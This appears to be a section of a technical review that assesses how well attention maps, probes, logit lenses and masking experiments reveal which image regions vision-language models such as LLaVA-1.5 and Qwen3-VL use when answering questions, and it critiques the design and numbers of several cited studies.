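These experiments don't identify which attention heads carry the content. Kim, Kang and colleagues looked for those heads in ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, 2025). They showed the models 200 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and asked them to name the single main object in each photograph in one word.

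They first disabled one head at a time by mean ablation, replacing the image's keys and values in that head with averages from 100 photographs. They then measured the answer's logit, the raw score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. In 80% of cases, no single head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. Either many heads contribute to the answer, or other heads compensate when one is disabled.

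They therefore disabled many heads at once. For each photograph they disabled a random 75% of the heads, recorded the logit, and repeated this 10,000 times with different heads. After rescaling the logit so that 1 stands for the intact model and 0 for the model with every head disabled, they fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is working and 0 if it isn't, and $\theta_n$ is the head's estimated contribution. The regression explained between 77% and 92% of the variance on average, depending on the model, for combinations that weren't used to fit it, so the heads' contributions are roughly additive.

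Kim and colleagues checked the ranking by disabling all heads and then switching them back on in order of $\theta_n$. They needed fewer heads to restore 80% of the logit this way than when they ordered heads by attention to the image or by the effect of disabling each one alone. It took many more heads to remove 80% of the logit from an intact model than to restore it, which is further evidence of backups. The ranking method shares a problem with knockout. It estimates each head's contribution in a model that has lost three quarters of its heads, so a head that does little in the intact model could get a high score.

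A head's contribution to the answer did not correlate significantly with how much it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended heavily to the image but contributed almost nothing to the answer. Choosing heads to display by their attention to the image is therefore a poor way to find the ones that matter.

The amount of attention is a better guide to which image tokens matter. Kim and colleagues repeated the regression for the LLaVA models, disabling random sets of image tokens instead of heads. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the tokens' contributions had a correlation of 0.70 with an attention map. However, they had weighted each head and each text position in that map by its measured effect on the answer. An ordinary map lacks this weighting, and even the weighted map accounts for only about half of the variation in the contributions. Many tokens with high attention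 were unnecessary, and only some of the object's tokens contributed. A few background tokens also contributed, perhaps because the encoder had stored information about the whole image in them.

Their results for the text tokens complicate the argument about backup routes. Image content went to the final position and to the tokens just before it that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and hardly any went to the words of the question. When only the final position and these start-of-turn tokens could receive image content, LLaVA-1.5 kept 98% of the logit that its most important heads produced. This fits the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for recognition, since the task was to name an object without a list of options.

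But Salazar and colleagues left such marker tokens out of both their patching and their knockouts. Image content could therefore have reached the final position through the markers, so the route that looks direct in the patching experiment might be partly indirect. That would also explain why blocking the direct link did no harm. They mention this possibility for the links from the question to the final position, but it applies equally to recognition. Blocking the links from the image to both the markers and the final position at once would show whether the question's tokens act as a backup.

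### Following indirect routes

An attention map could in principle include indirect routes. Attention rollout tries to do this by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. In its usual form, it starts with $R^{(0)} = I$, the identity matrix, and computes

$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right) R^{(\ell-1)}$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix represents the hidden state that each position keeps from the layer before. Suppose the word "plate" gives the donut a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, the final position gives "plate" 0.6 in the second, and the final position never attends to the donut itself. An ordinary map from the final position is dark over the donut. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, so the donut gets a score of 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075.

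Rollout assumes that a token contributes in proportion to its attention weight, so it greatly overstates the contribution of visual attention sinks. It also assumes that attention and the retained hidden state always contribute half each, that the feed-forward networks don't change the mixture, and that all heads matter equally. The head attribution results make this last assumption especially doubtful. Rollout's scores are also the same whichever answer we want to explain.

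Gradient-weighted relevancy addresses some of these problems. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score $y$ with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over heads:

$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{mean}_h \max\left(0,\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\right), \qquad R^{(\ell)} = R^{(\ell-1)} + \bar{A}^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}$$

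The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by its own gradient. This brings the value vectors back in. Because the attention output is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}$$

So each product has the same form as the contributions in the red mug example, with $\partial y / \partial o_i$ in place of the direction that favours "red". The bare wall would score close to zero despite its weight of 0.70. The blue napkin would score exactly zero, because the method discards contributions that count against the answer.

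A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to one link while everything else stays fixed, and relevancy assumes that this effect indicates how much the link matters. That assumption is weakest when the model has backup routes. If two routes both carry "donut" and the model is already confident, a slight change to either barely affects the answer, so both can score low even though blocking both would change it.

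Both methods also assume that a position passes on the content it took in. The word "plate" may gather content from the donut in one layer and pass on only its own meaning in a later one. Rollout would still count this as a route from the donut to the answer, and relevancy could too if both links have positive scores. Patching in the hidden state of "plate" from a picture with a bagel would show whether the donut's content reached the answer through that word.

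## What probes find in the model's internal states

Probes and lenses take a hidden state from the model and test what a separate tool can recover from it. Rollout and relevancy don't examine what the hidden state at the word "plate" contains, so they can't show whether "plate" passed on the donut's content.

### Linear probes

Suppose we want to know whether the hidden state at the final position distinguishes a donut from a bagel. We photograph a few thousand plates with one or the other, run the model on each picture with the same question, and save the hidden state $h$ from one layer. A linear probe learns a vector $w$ and a number $b$ from some of the pictures and estimates

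$$P(\text{donut} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

We then measure its accuracy on the remaining pictures. The model itself stays unchanged throughout.

If the probe's accuracy is well above chance, the hidden states for donuts and bagels differ along some direction, and the difference carries over to new pictures. But if the donuts in our collection usually come with a coffee cup, the probe may have learned to detect cups rather than donuts, just as Vo and colleagues' leg-counting probe may have learned to detect traces of editing.

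A probe that scores at chance is harder to interpret, because the model may store the distinction in a form that no single direction captures, or at another position, or the probe may have had too few examples. Probing several stages of the model can help locate where information is lost. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models' final answers with probes on the output of the vision encoder, the projection and the language model. If the score drops from one stage to the next, the model may have lost the information there or only changed its form. A weak result at the encoder doesn't necessarily mean the model will answer wrongly. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues disabled parts of self-attention in three models and concluded that the language model can make up for weak visual features.

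### Logit lens and tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's own output layer to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

$$z_\ell = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row per word, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer. The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary.

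In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) showed PaliGemma a dog with a collar and asked whether the dog was wearing one. The model's attention was concentrated on the dog, but it answered "No" with a probability of 55%. The logit lens showed "Yes" gaining through the first ten of the 18 layers and then losing ground up to layer 14, so the intermediate states leaned towards the right answer. It is less clear whether the collar caused this, since "Yes" might gain in those layers for any question of this kind. Running the lens on the same dog without a collar would help settle that.

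A word's absence from the logit lens means little in early layers, where the hidden states may hold information in a form the output layer can't interpret. The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$z_\ell = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $c_\ell$ until the resulting probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. If the tuned lens shows "donut" at layer 12, the hidden state there already predicts that answer. But the correction can use anything in the hidden state that predicts the answer, including information the later layers don't use. If the lens doesn't show "donut", the hidden state may still contain information about the donut, because training fits the correction to the model's answers, not to the contents of the image.

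Researchers also apply lenses to image tokens, but the language model may have added the words they find there. Neo and colleagues found number words in the late hidden states of background patches, and the language model had evidently added these itself. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each image token with the model's *input* vectors for words. This works even before the token enters the language model, when any meaning in it must come from the encoder and the projection. In LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and a Qwen2.5-VL model, the method found the names of annotated objects in early and middle layers more often than the logit lens did. However, the criterion was lenient, because a name counted as found if it was among the five closest words for any image token, and LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens. The result therefore shows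 that at least one image token matches the object's name, but not that the tokens covering the object do.

Fan and colleagues also report that about 40% of image tokens carry no meaning specific to the image. They count the vision encoder's sinks among these tokens, although Luo and colleagues had found that the sinks carry the main subject of the picture. Fan and colleagues' evidence is that the sinks are nearly identical across images (cosine similarity above 0.99) and that removing them barely changes LLaVA-1.5's average score, from 52.7 to 52.8.

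Neither result shows that the sinks are empty. If two vectors share a component of length 100, and each also has its own component of length 10 that is perpendicular to the shared one and to the other vector's, their cosine is 0.99, but a probe could easily use the smaller components. Removing sinks that convey that the picture shows a cat would do no harm if the other tokens convey it too. Luo and colleagues had the model answer questions from the sinks alone, which is more direct evidence that the sinks contain something.

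### The token activation map

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, turn the logit lens into a heat map. To explain the generated word $t$, they take the final hidden state $h_j$ of each image token and multiply it by the output layer's vector for that word, $w_t$, keeping only positive results:

$$A_j^t = \max(0,\; h_j \cdot w_t)$$

A patch is bright if its final hidden state favours the word. These raw maps often highlight related objects as well. In one of their examples, the model has already written "plate", and the map for "fork" lights up over the plate too. They therefore subtract a combination of the maps for all earlier words, including those in the prompt:

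$$\bar{A}^t = \max\left(0,\; \mathcal{D}\left(A^t - s \sum_k r_k A^k\right)\right)$$

The weights $r_k$ sum to one and are larger for earlier words whose hidden states favour $t$. The factor $s$ scales the subtracted map to match the original as closely as possible, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a filter that removes isolated bright patches.

Li and colleagues measured how much the maps overlap with hand-drawn object outlines, as a share of the total area the two cover. On COCO captions with Qwen2-VL-2B, the full method scored 27.4%, the raw projection 21.2% and attention 8.2%. Part of the gap may come from sinks. The study used an automatic threshold to decide which patches count as bright, and a few extremely bright sinks can push such a threshold above everything else on the map.

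Li and colleagues state that these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. They argue that tests that remove parts of the image don't work well for generated text, because the text changes. But without such a test, a well-placed map doesn't show that the model needed the highlighted patches.

The way the map is built also gives reason to doubt that it shows what the model used. It is built from the image tokens' states after the last layer, which cannot influence the answer because each layer attends only to states from the layer before. When the image comes before the question, the raw map for "donut" is also the same for every question, and only the subtraction depends on the text. The raw map would therefore be the same whether the model named the donut based on the donut itself or on the bakery box.

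A bright patch on this map therefore shows that "donut" can be decoded there, but a dark patch may still hold information in a form that doesn't resemble an output word. Li and colleagues found that the maps for numbers were less distinct than those for objects, which would make them less useful for the five-legged dog.

### Why decodable doesn't mean used

The main objection to all of these tools is that the model may never use the information they recover. Researchers have proposed two remedies, each for a different part of the problem.

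Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. They worked with text and gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising which word has which. They defined a probe's selectivity as

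$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

For images, we might train a probe to classify whether the object on a plate is edible. The control task gives each kind of object a random label, so muffins and staplers might share one label and donuts and mugs the other. If the probe learns these random labels just as well, its success on edibility may only mean that it has memorised a label for each kind of object. Hewitt and Liang found that non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones on a real task but were much better at learning random labels.

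Control tasks don't detect when a probe relies on coffee cups or editing traces, because those are real regularities in the data. The tasks also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) address use directly in *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe, take its direction $\hat{w}$ (rescaled to length 1), and remove that direction from the hidden state:

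$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

They then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. They run the rest of the model on the cleaned hidden states and check whether its predictions change. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. In the text model BERT, how easily they could decode a property did not predict how much removing it affected the model's predictions.

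In our example, we would remove everything that linearly separates donuts from bagels at the final position and see whether the model still answers "A donut". If the answer changes and the random control does not change it, the model was probably using that information. If the answer stays the same, the model may hold the information non-linearly, or the next layer may read it again from the image tokens. Backup routes are as much of a problem here as for attention knockout. Removing a direction also removes anything correlated with it, so the answer could change because the removal also erased information about the coffee cup.

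### Answers that fall short of the hidden states

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) show how large the gap between decodable information and answers can be. They joined four vision encoders to the same language model and kept the encoders frozen, so that each was identical inside and outside the full model. They then compared the full model's answers on six visual tasks with a direct readout of the encoder. Three of the tasks involve choosing which of four lettered points in one image matches a marked point in another. For these, the readout picks the candidate whose encoder features are most similar to those at the marked point. Only the depth task used a trained readout.

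The percentages correct for the encoder DINOv2 were:

| Task | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Match the same point in two views | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 25 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 25 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 50 |
| Which painting has the same style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 50 |
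| Which image shows a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 25–33 |

Fu and colleagues found that on most of these tasks the model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, and chose each letter about as often. They saw similar drops from the encoder to the full model in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL.

Fu and colleagues next applied the readouts to the image tokens after the projection and after each layer of the language model. The scores mostly held up. With DINOv2, scores on two tasks dropped sharply in the final layer, but by then no position can use the image tokens. They note that a failed readout would not have shown the information was gone, since the language model might use it in some other way.

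They conclude that the language model doesn't make effective use of information that is easy to access. The claim that the model underuses the information is well supported, but the information may be less accessible than it looks. In the matching tasks, the readout is given the locations of the five points and the calculation to perform. The model has to find the points, connect the letters to them, compare features across two images and write down a letter. But the need to find the points can't be the whole explanation, because the full model also did much worse than the readouts for style and for the different object, which don't need any locations.

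Fu and colleagues also trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples per task, keeping the number of adjustable parameters the same. Training the language model improved answers most. In the matching tasks, it also increased attention to the marked points and their letters, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. Training the encoder or the projection did not do so consistently. Better answers on these tasks therefore came with more attention to the relevant places, which is modest evidence that the attention matters.

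The readouts use hidden states at the image tokens, so they show that the content is still present at those tokens, but not whether any of it reached the position where the model produces its answer.

### Information at the final position

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) examined that position. They used drawings of three to ten simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained small non-linear probes to recover facts about the picture from the hidden state that produces the answer, from tuned-lens projections of it, and from the final logits. The projections were the scores of two words at every layer. For the final logits, they used either the top two, in effect "yes" and "no", or a larger set of the highest-scoring words.

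For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes' accuracy in percent was:

| Fact | Guessing | Hidden state, best layer | Tuned lens, two words | Top two logits | Top logits, two per layer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 12 | 83 | 65 | 16 | 84 |
| Its shape | 33 | 100 | 96 | 40 | 96 |
| Its material | 50 | 83 | 73 | 52 | 69 |
| Its size | 50 | 89 | 84 | 59 | 78 |
| Shapes of the other objects | 50 | 81 | 71 | 50 | 68 |
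| Sizes of the other objects | 50 | 74 | 57 | 50 | 50 |

The last column covers 66 to 82 logits, depending on the model. The two-word lens projection has the same number of values, and overall the logits hold about as much information about the object as the projection does.

The first two rows are weaker evidence about vision because the question always names the shape and often the colour, so the probe could recover them from the words alone. Material and size are better tests because most questions mention neither. Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the properties that the question mentioned from those it didn't, and found that probes could recover both from the larger sets of logits, with somewhat higher accuracy for the mentioned ones.

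When the question is whether there is a blue sphere, the hidden state behind the answer also contains the sphere's size and material and something about its neighbours. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that these additional facts don't in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". This is a clear case of information that can be decoded at the position where the model answers but doesn't affect the answer. Decoding the donut from the final position therefore wouldn't show that the donut determined the answer.

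The same experiment shows that a probe can fail even when the information is present. The probe recovered the colour in 84% of cases when given about one logit per layer, but performed at chance when given fifteen per layer. The larger set includes the smaller one, so it can't contain less information. The probe most likely overfitted, as Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest.

### Attention and probes on the same answers

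Mann and colleagues compared attention and probes directly in the VLM Reliability Probe, which covers LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They tested the common assumption that a sharply focused attention map indicates a trustworthy answer. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) report mostly the same results in a second paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*.

For each layer, they averaged the attention from the answer to the image over heads and computed two measures of focus. One is the entropy of the attention over all patches, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention. The other is the number of separate clusters formed by the patches with the most attention, minus one. They used 3,090 questions: 1,000 from POPE, 90 open-ended, and 2,000 about counts and spatial relations.

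The correlation between the number of clusters and whether the answer was right was 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.036. For entropy it was −0.012. On POPE alone, they compared several ways to predict whether an answer is right. The scores are AUROC in percent, this time for ranking right answers above wrong ones:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
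| Focus of attention | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 54.1 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 78.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 95.6 | 73.8 | 97.1 |

A bright, compact spot on an attention map is evidently no reason to trust an answer, but the maps do contain some information about whether the answer is correct. A neural network trained on LLaVA-1.5's maps from all 32 layers scored 72.5% at predicting correctness.

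The result is much weaker evidence on whether attention shows what the model used, because Mann and colleagues measured how focused attention was, not whether it was on the right region. A map focused on a sink counts as sharp, and averaging over heads makes sinks more likely to dominate. Many POPE questions also ask about objects that aren't in the picture, so there is no right region to focus on. Other questions don't need a focused map. Mann and colleagues found that 22% of right answers came with scattered attention, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is a rainy day. A model can also read out a region and still answer wrongly, so even a perfect measure of what it read out might predict correctness poorly.

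The probe has a related limitation, because it predicts whether the answer is right, not what the image contains. On yes-or-no questions, if the model answers "yes" and the probe correctly predicts that the answer is wrong, the object must be absent. A score above 95% would therefore let someone correct many of the model's mistakes, which would be remarkable if the probe used visual evidence that the model had not used. The probe may instead have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong. POPE's harder questions ask about absent objects that often occur with the ones in the picture, so the object's name alone could help the probe predict a mistake. A probe trained on the same questions with blank images would show how much of the score depends on the picture.

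The probe's advantage over the model's own confidence also varies. On two other datasets, VQAv2 and TextVQA, the probe was better in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the model's confidence scored 89.2% and the probe 79.5%.

Some of the reported numbers need checking. In the second paper, each model has exactly the same probe score on POPE as on the 90 open-ended questions, which is very unlikely for such different tests. The first paper seems to give PaliGemma 83.4% on the open-ended questions, but the second gives 73.8%. A caption in the first paper also attributes large drops in accuracy to removing single neurons, while that paper's text and tables show almost no drop. A linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer reached only 62.0%, so the headline score depends heavily on the layer or the type of probe.

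In one of two interventions, Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, which reduced accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They take this to show that attention is causally necessary, but they report no comparison with masking a random 30%, which might have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

The second intervention is closer to amnesic probing. It disabled the five neurons (single components of the hidden state) in LLaVA-1.5's last layer that a probe relied on most. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four answers, while disabling five random neurons changed nothing. Accuracy on questions about identifying objects fell from 100% to 91.7%, which could be as little as one mistake in twelve questions. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, disabling the top ten neurons changed accuracy by less than a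 point. Either these models don't rely on what the probe found, or they also hold it in many other neurons. Removing whole directions from the hidden state until no probe succeeds would help distinguish these explanations.

### When attention and probes disagree

A more informative comparison would take one region and one fact at a time, measuring attention on the region and probing for the fact at both the region's image tokens and the final position. Liu and colleagues found high attention on the evidence when answers were wrong, but they didn't probe for its content, so their cases could fall under any of the "high" rows below. In the "low" rows, a fact can still reach the answer indirectly, since Kaduri and colleagues found image content in the prompt's tokens.

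The table assumes that the probe has passed a control task and that the question's wording doesn't give the fact away.

| Attention on the region | Where a probe recovers the fact | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| High | At the region and at the final position | The fact was available where the model forms its answer, and this region is a likely source. The answer may still not depend on it, as with the size of the blue sphere. |
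| High | Only at the region | Attention may have carried something else, such as the colour of the dog's legs instead of their number. The map is not evidence that the model read out the fact. |
| High | Nowhere | The bright patch may be a sink, or the encoder may have missed the detail. The probe may also be too weak. |
| Low | At the region and at the final position | The fact may have travelled through the question's tokens, or come from another region. The dark map is not evidence that the region was unused. |
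| Low | Only at the region | The model probably registered the fact without using it for this answer, unless the final position holds it in a form the probe misses. |
| Low | Nowhere | Nothing suggests that the model read out the fact, but only an intervention could rule it out. |
| High or low | Only at the final position | The fact probably came from another region or from prior knowledge. |

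## Removing regions and changing attention: does the answer change?

Showing that an answer depends on information about a region requires an intervention, because probes can only show that the information was available where the model forms its answer. Researchers can cover the region and ask the question again, or leave the image alone and change how much attention the model gives the region.

### Necessity, sufficiency and redundant evidence

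Suppose a photograph shows a crossroads with two identical signs, one on the left and one on the right, both reading "Elm Street". A user asks "What street is this?" and the model answers "Elm Street". Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for the image $x$, let $x_{-R}$ be the image with region $R$ covered, and let $x_R$ be the image with everything except $R$ covered. Then

$$R \text{ is necessary if } f(x_{-R}) \neq f(x), \qquad R \text{ is sufficient if } f(x_R) = f(x)$$

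A model that reads signs reliably would answer as follows:

| Visible signs | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both | Elm Street |
| Only the left one | Elm Street |
| Only the right one | Elm Street |
| Neither | No street name, or a guess |

The model can answer from either sign alone, but it needs at least one. If we covered the signs only one at a time, we would wrongly conclude that it needed neither. Covering the signs also doesn't show how the model used them in the original photograph. It may have combined both, or it may have used only the left one and switched to the right one when the left was covered. We can conclude only that it read at least one of them.

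The opposite can happen too. If the user asks which sign is closer to the camera, both signs are necessary and neither is sufficient.

A deletion test covers the region that a map highlights and checks whether the answer changes more often than when it covers a random region of the same size. The comparison is needed because covering any part of an image changes some answers. Mann and colleagues reported no such comparison for the masking that lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 8.2 points. In *AnswerMap*, covering a random eighth of the image changed 8.2% of a newer model's right answers on TextVQA, so a drop of that size may have little to do with attention.

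Redundancy may be common. *AnswerMap* reports that Song, Wang and colleagues, in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026), found that the faithfulness of attention varies by input and that often no single attended region is necessary. This is what we would expect in the example of the two road signs, but it could also occur when the attention map highlights irrelevant patches. Covering all the attended regions at once would distinguish these cases, because the answer should change if the regions are the road signs but not if they are irrelevant patches.

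### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* builds its map from sufficiency. The researchers cut the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands. They showed the model each band on its own and asked whether it contained what the user's query was about. The score of the cell where row band $i$ crosses column band $j$ is the product of the two probabilities of "yes":

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

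This takes 16 questions for 64 cells. The map shows which rows and columns contain the object, but not which row goes with which column. If the left road sign is high in the picture and the right one is low, the map will also highlight two empty cells, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

The researchers tested this map and several others in two ways, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The agreement test asks the model to point at an object and measures the probability that the map ranks the cell with that point above a random cell. The deletion test greys out the eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of the image, and counts how many right answers change. The results were:

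| Map | Agreement, AUC | Right answers changed, TextVQA | Right answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*, eight bands | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevancy | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation map | 0.69 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.46 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
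| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Combining a grid of three bands with a grid of five raised *AnswerMap*'s agreement to 0.85. On TextVQA, the regions with the most attention mattered about twice as much as random ones, which is some evidence that attention shows what the model used. On GQA, they mattered no more than random ones. Attention did no better on the GQA questions that weren't yes-or-no, so yes-or-no questions don't explain this result.

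These are bad results for ordinary attention maps, but the agreement test provides little evidence about what a model used. On RefCOCOg, the dataset behind the agreement column, Qwen3-VL-4B pointed to the right object 94.5% of the time, so agreeing with its pointing is nearly the same as locating the object. The test therefore bears on the measurement premise, not on whether the model's answer depended on that region.

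The agreement score for attention also seems unusually low, at 0.38, which means that the object typically ranked below about 60% of the image. The paper's explanation is sinks, but a few extremely bright cells could lower the score by only a few points, because it depends only on the order of the cells. Perhaps the layer also favours some parts of every image, such as the edges. The layer described as best scored lower than the last layer on all three datasets in the agreement test, so the researchers probably chose it by some other measure. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the best layer reached 0.63, against 0.82 for *AnswerMap*.

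The deletion test is more relevant to whether the answer depended on a region. When covering eight cells changes the answer and covering random cells usually doesn't, the answer probably depended on something in those eight. But this is evidence about the region, however it was chosen, and a box drawn by a person might pass the test just as well. Asking separate questions about isolated strips doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its original answer. In the breakfast photograph, the model could answer "yes" for the strip with the donut even if it had originally based its answer, "A donut", on the bakery box.

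Nearly half of the right answers on TextVQA also stayed right after *AnswerMap*'s region was deleted. Some of those images may contain the answer twice, and in others the map may have missed it.

### Deletion tests on corrected attention maps

None of the attention maps in that comparison were corrected for sinks. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Bits, Not Boxes* how much this can matter. They averaged attention over heads and layers in Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the image token that received the most attention was in the top left corner on 89% of held-out test questions. The top token was on the relevant object only 9.7% of the time, while a random token would be there 19.3% of the time.

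They corrected the maps with the generic prompt from *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, but separately for each head. If $P(n)$ is the share of a head's attention on the image that goes to token $n$, its score is

$$d(n) = \log_2 P_{\text{question}}(n) - \log_2 P_{\text{generic}}(n)$$

Suppose a sink gets 40% of the attention on the image under both prompts, while a patch of the donut gets 0.5% under the generic prompt and 4% under the question. The sink scores 0 and the donut patch scores 3. When combining the heads and layers, Fu and colleagues gave more weight to those in which the question changed where attention went within the image. They ignored changes in the total attention on the image.

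Across six models, the resulting map peaked on the right object for 72% of questions about COCO photographs, compared with 22% for plain average attention. The older correction, averaged over all layers, reached 66%.

As a causal test, Fu and colleagues covered parts of the image in the order given by the map and tracked the probability of the first word of the model's original answer. They then started from a covered image and restored the parts in the same order. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly as parts are covered and rise quickly as they are restored. On COCO, their map did better than the others they compared, including relevancy, rollout and the token activation map.

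So the attention weights contain better information about what the answer depends on than an uncorrected map shows. The comparison didn't include *AnswerMap*, so it is less clear how the corrected map would compare with it. The COCO questions were only about whether an object was present or what colour it was, and the researchers had tuned three settings on other COCO images.

### Scaling down and blocking attention

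Covering pixels tests whether the region matters, but not whether the attention on it does. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (Ou, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests the attention itself by reducing Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the regions relevant to the answer while leaving the image unchanged. On 100 randomly chosen GQA questions, the model got 14 right with normal attention, 11 with the weights on those regions halved, 10 with them cut to a tenth and 3 with them set to zero.

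The score fell, as we would expect if the attention mattered, but the experiment is small. The drops from 14% to 11% and 10% could easily be chance, and only complete removal had a clear effect. The 14% score is also surprisingly low given that the older LLaVA-1.5 gets 62% on GQA, so the prompt or the scoring may have been unusual. Ou and colleagues report no comparison with an irrelevant region of the same size.

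Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, provide stronger evidence from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. For each image token, they took the largest attention weight between it and any text token in each layer, and averaged these over the layers. They then blocked attention between the text and some of the image tokens:

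- When they blocked the 90% of image tokens with the least attention, performance stayed about the same.
- When they blocked the 10% with the most attention, the score on TextVQA fell by more than half. The fall was smaller on datasets with larger objects.

About 58 of the 576 image tokens, selected by the amount of attention they received, were enough to keep the model's performance stable. This is among the best evidence that attention weights indicate what a model needs, and it agrees with the results from *VisiPruner* for the middle layers of the same model.

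However, any attention knockout inflates the remaining attention weights, and blocking the top tokens inflates them more because it removes much more attention than blocking an equal number of others. The two conditions therefore differ in how much they disturb the model as well as in which tokens they remove. The result also applies to the 58 tokens as a group. Many of them could be unnecessary, so it doesn't show that any single high-attention patch is the source of the answer.

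Liu and colleagues also estimated how much the model could gain from ignoring distracting tokens. For each question, they tried nine masks, which blocked between 10% and 90% of the image tokens, and counted the question as correct if any mask led to the right answer. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.6% on RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes), from 47.8% to 49.9% on TextVQA, and from 47.0% to 50.3% on a counting test. They attribute the gains to the removal of irrelevant regions, but almost any nine disturbances would raise accuracy somewhat under this scoring, especially when there are few possible answers. The gains are small for such generous scoring, which suggests that distraction explains few of the model's errors.

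### Masking and steering chosen heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, changed the attention of selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. To select them, they ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to a known target region and took the top 100. They did this in twelve ways, varying the images, the type of question and whether they measured attention from the last position in the prompt, the words of the question or the generated answer.

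To test whether the model needed the 100 heads, they stopped those heads from attending to the image and asked the model which of four things a photograph showed. Heads chosen by attention from the words in requests such as "Find the truck" were needed, since masking them lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points more than it did with an unrelated photograph. This difference was close to zero for 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Heads chosen by attention from the last position did not produce a larger difference than all of their random controls in any setting.

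This partly supports attention maps, because the researchers picked the heads only by where they attended, and the model needed them. Random sets of heads with similar amounts of attention on the image didn't reproduce the effect, so where the heads attended mattered. The result weakens the case for the common practice of drawing maps from the last position. It also fits the finding by Salazar and colleagues that image content tends to go through the question's words when the prompt lists the possible answers, as this one did. But the mask covered the whole image, so the test doesn't show which region the model needed the heads for.

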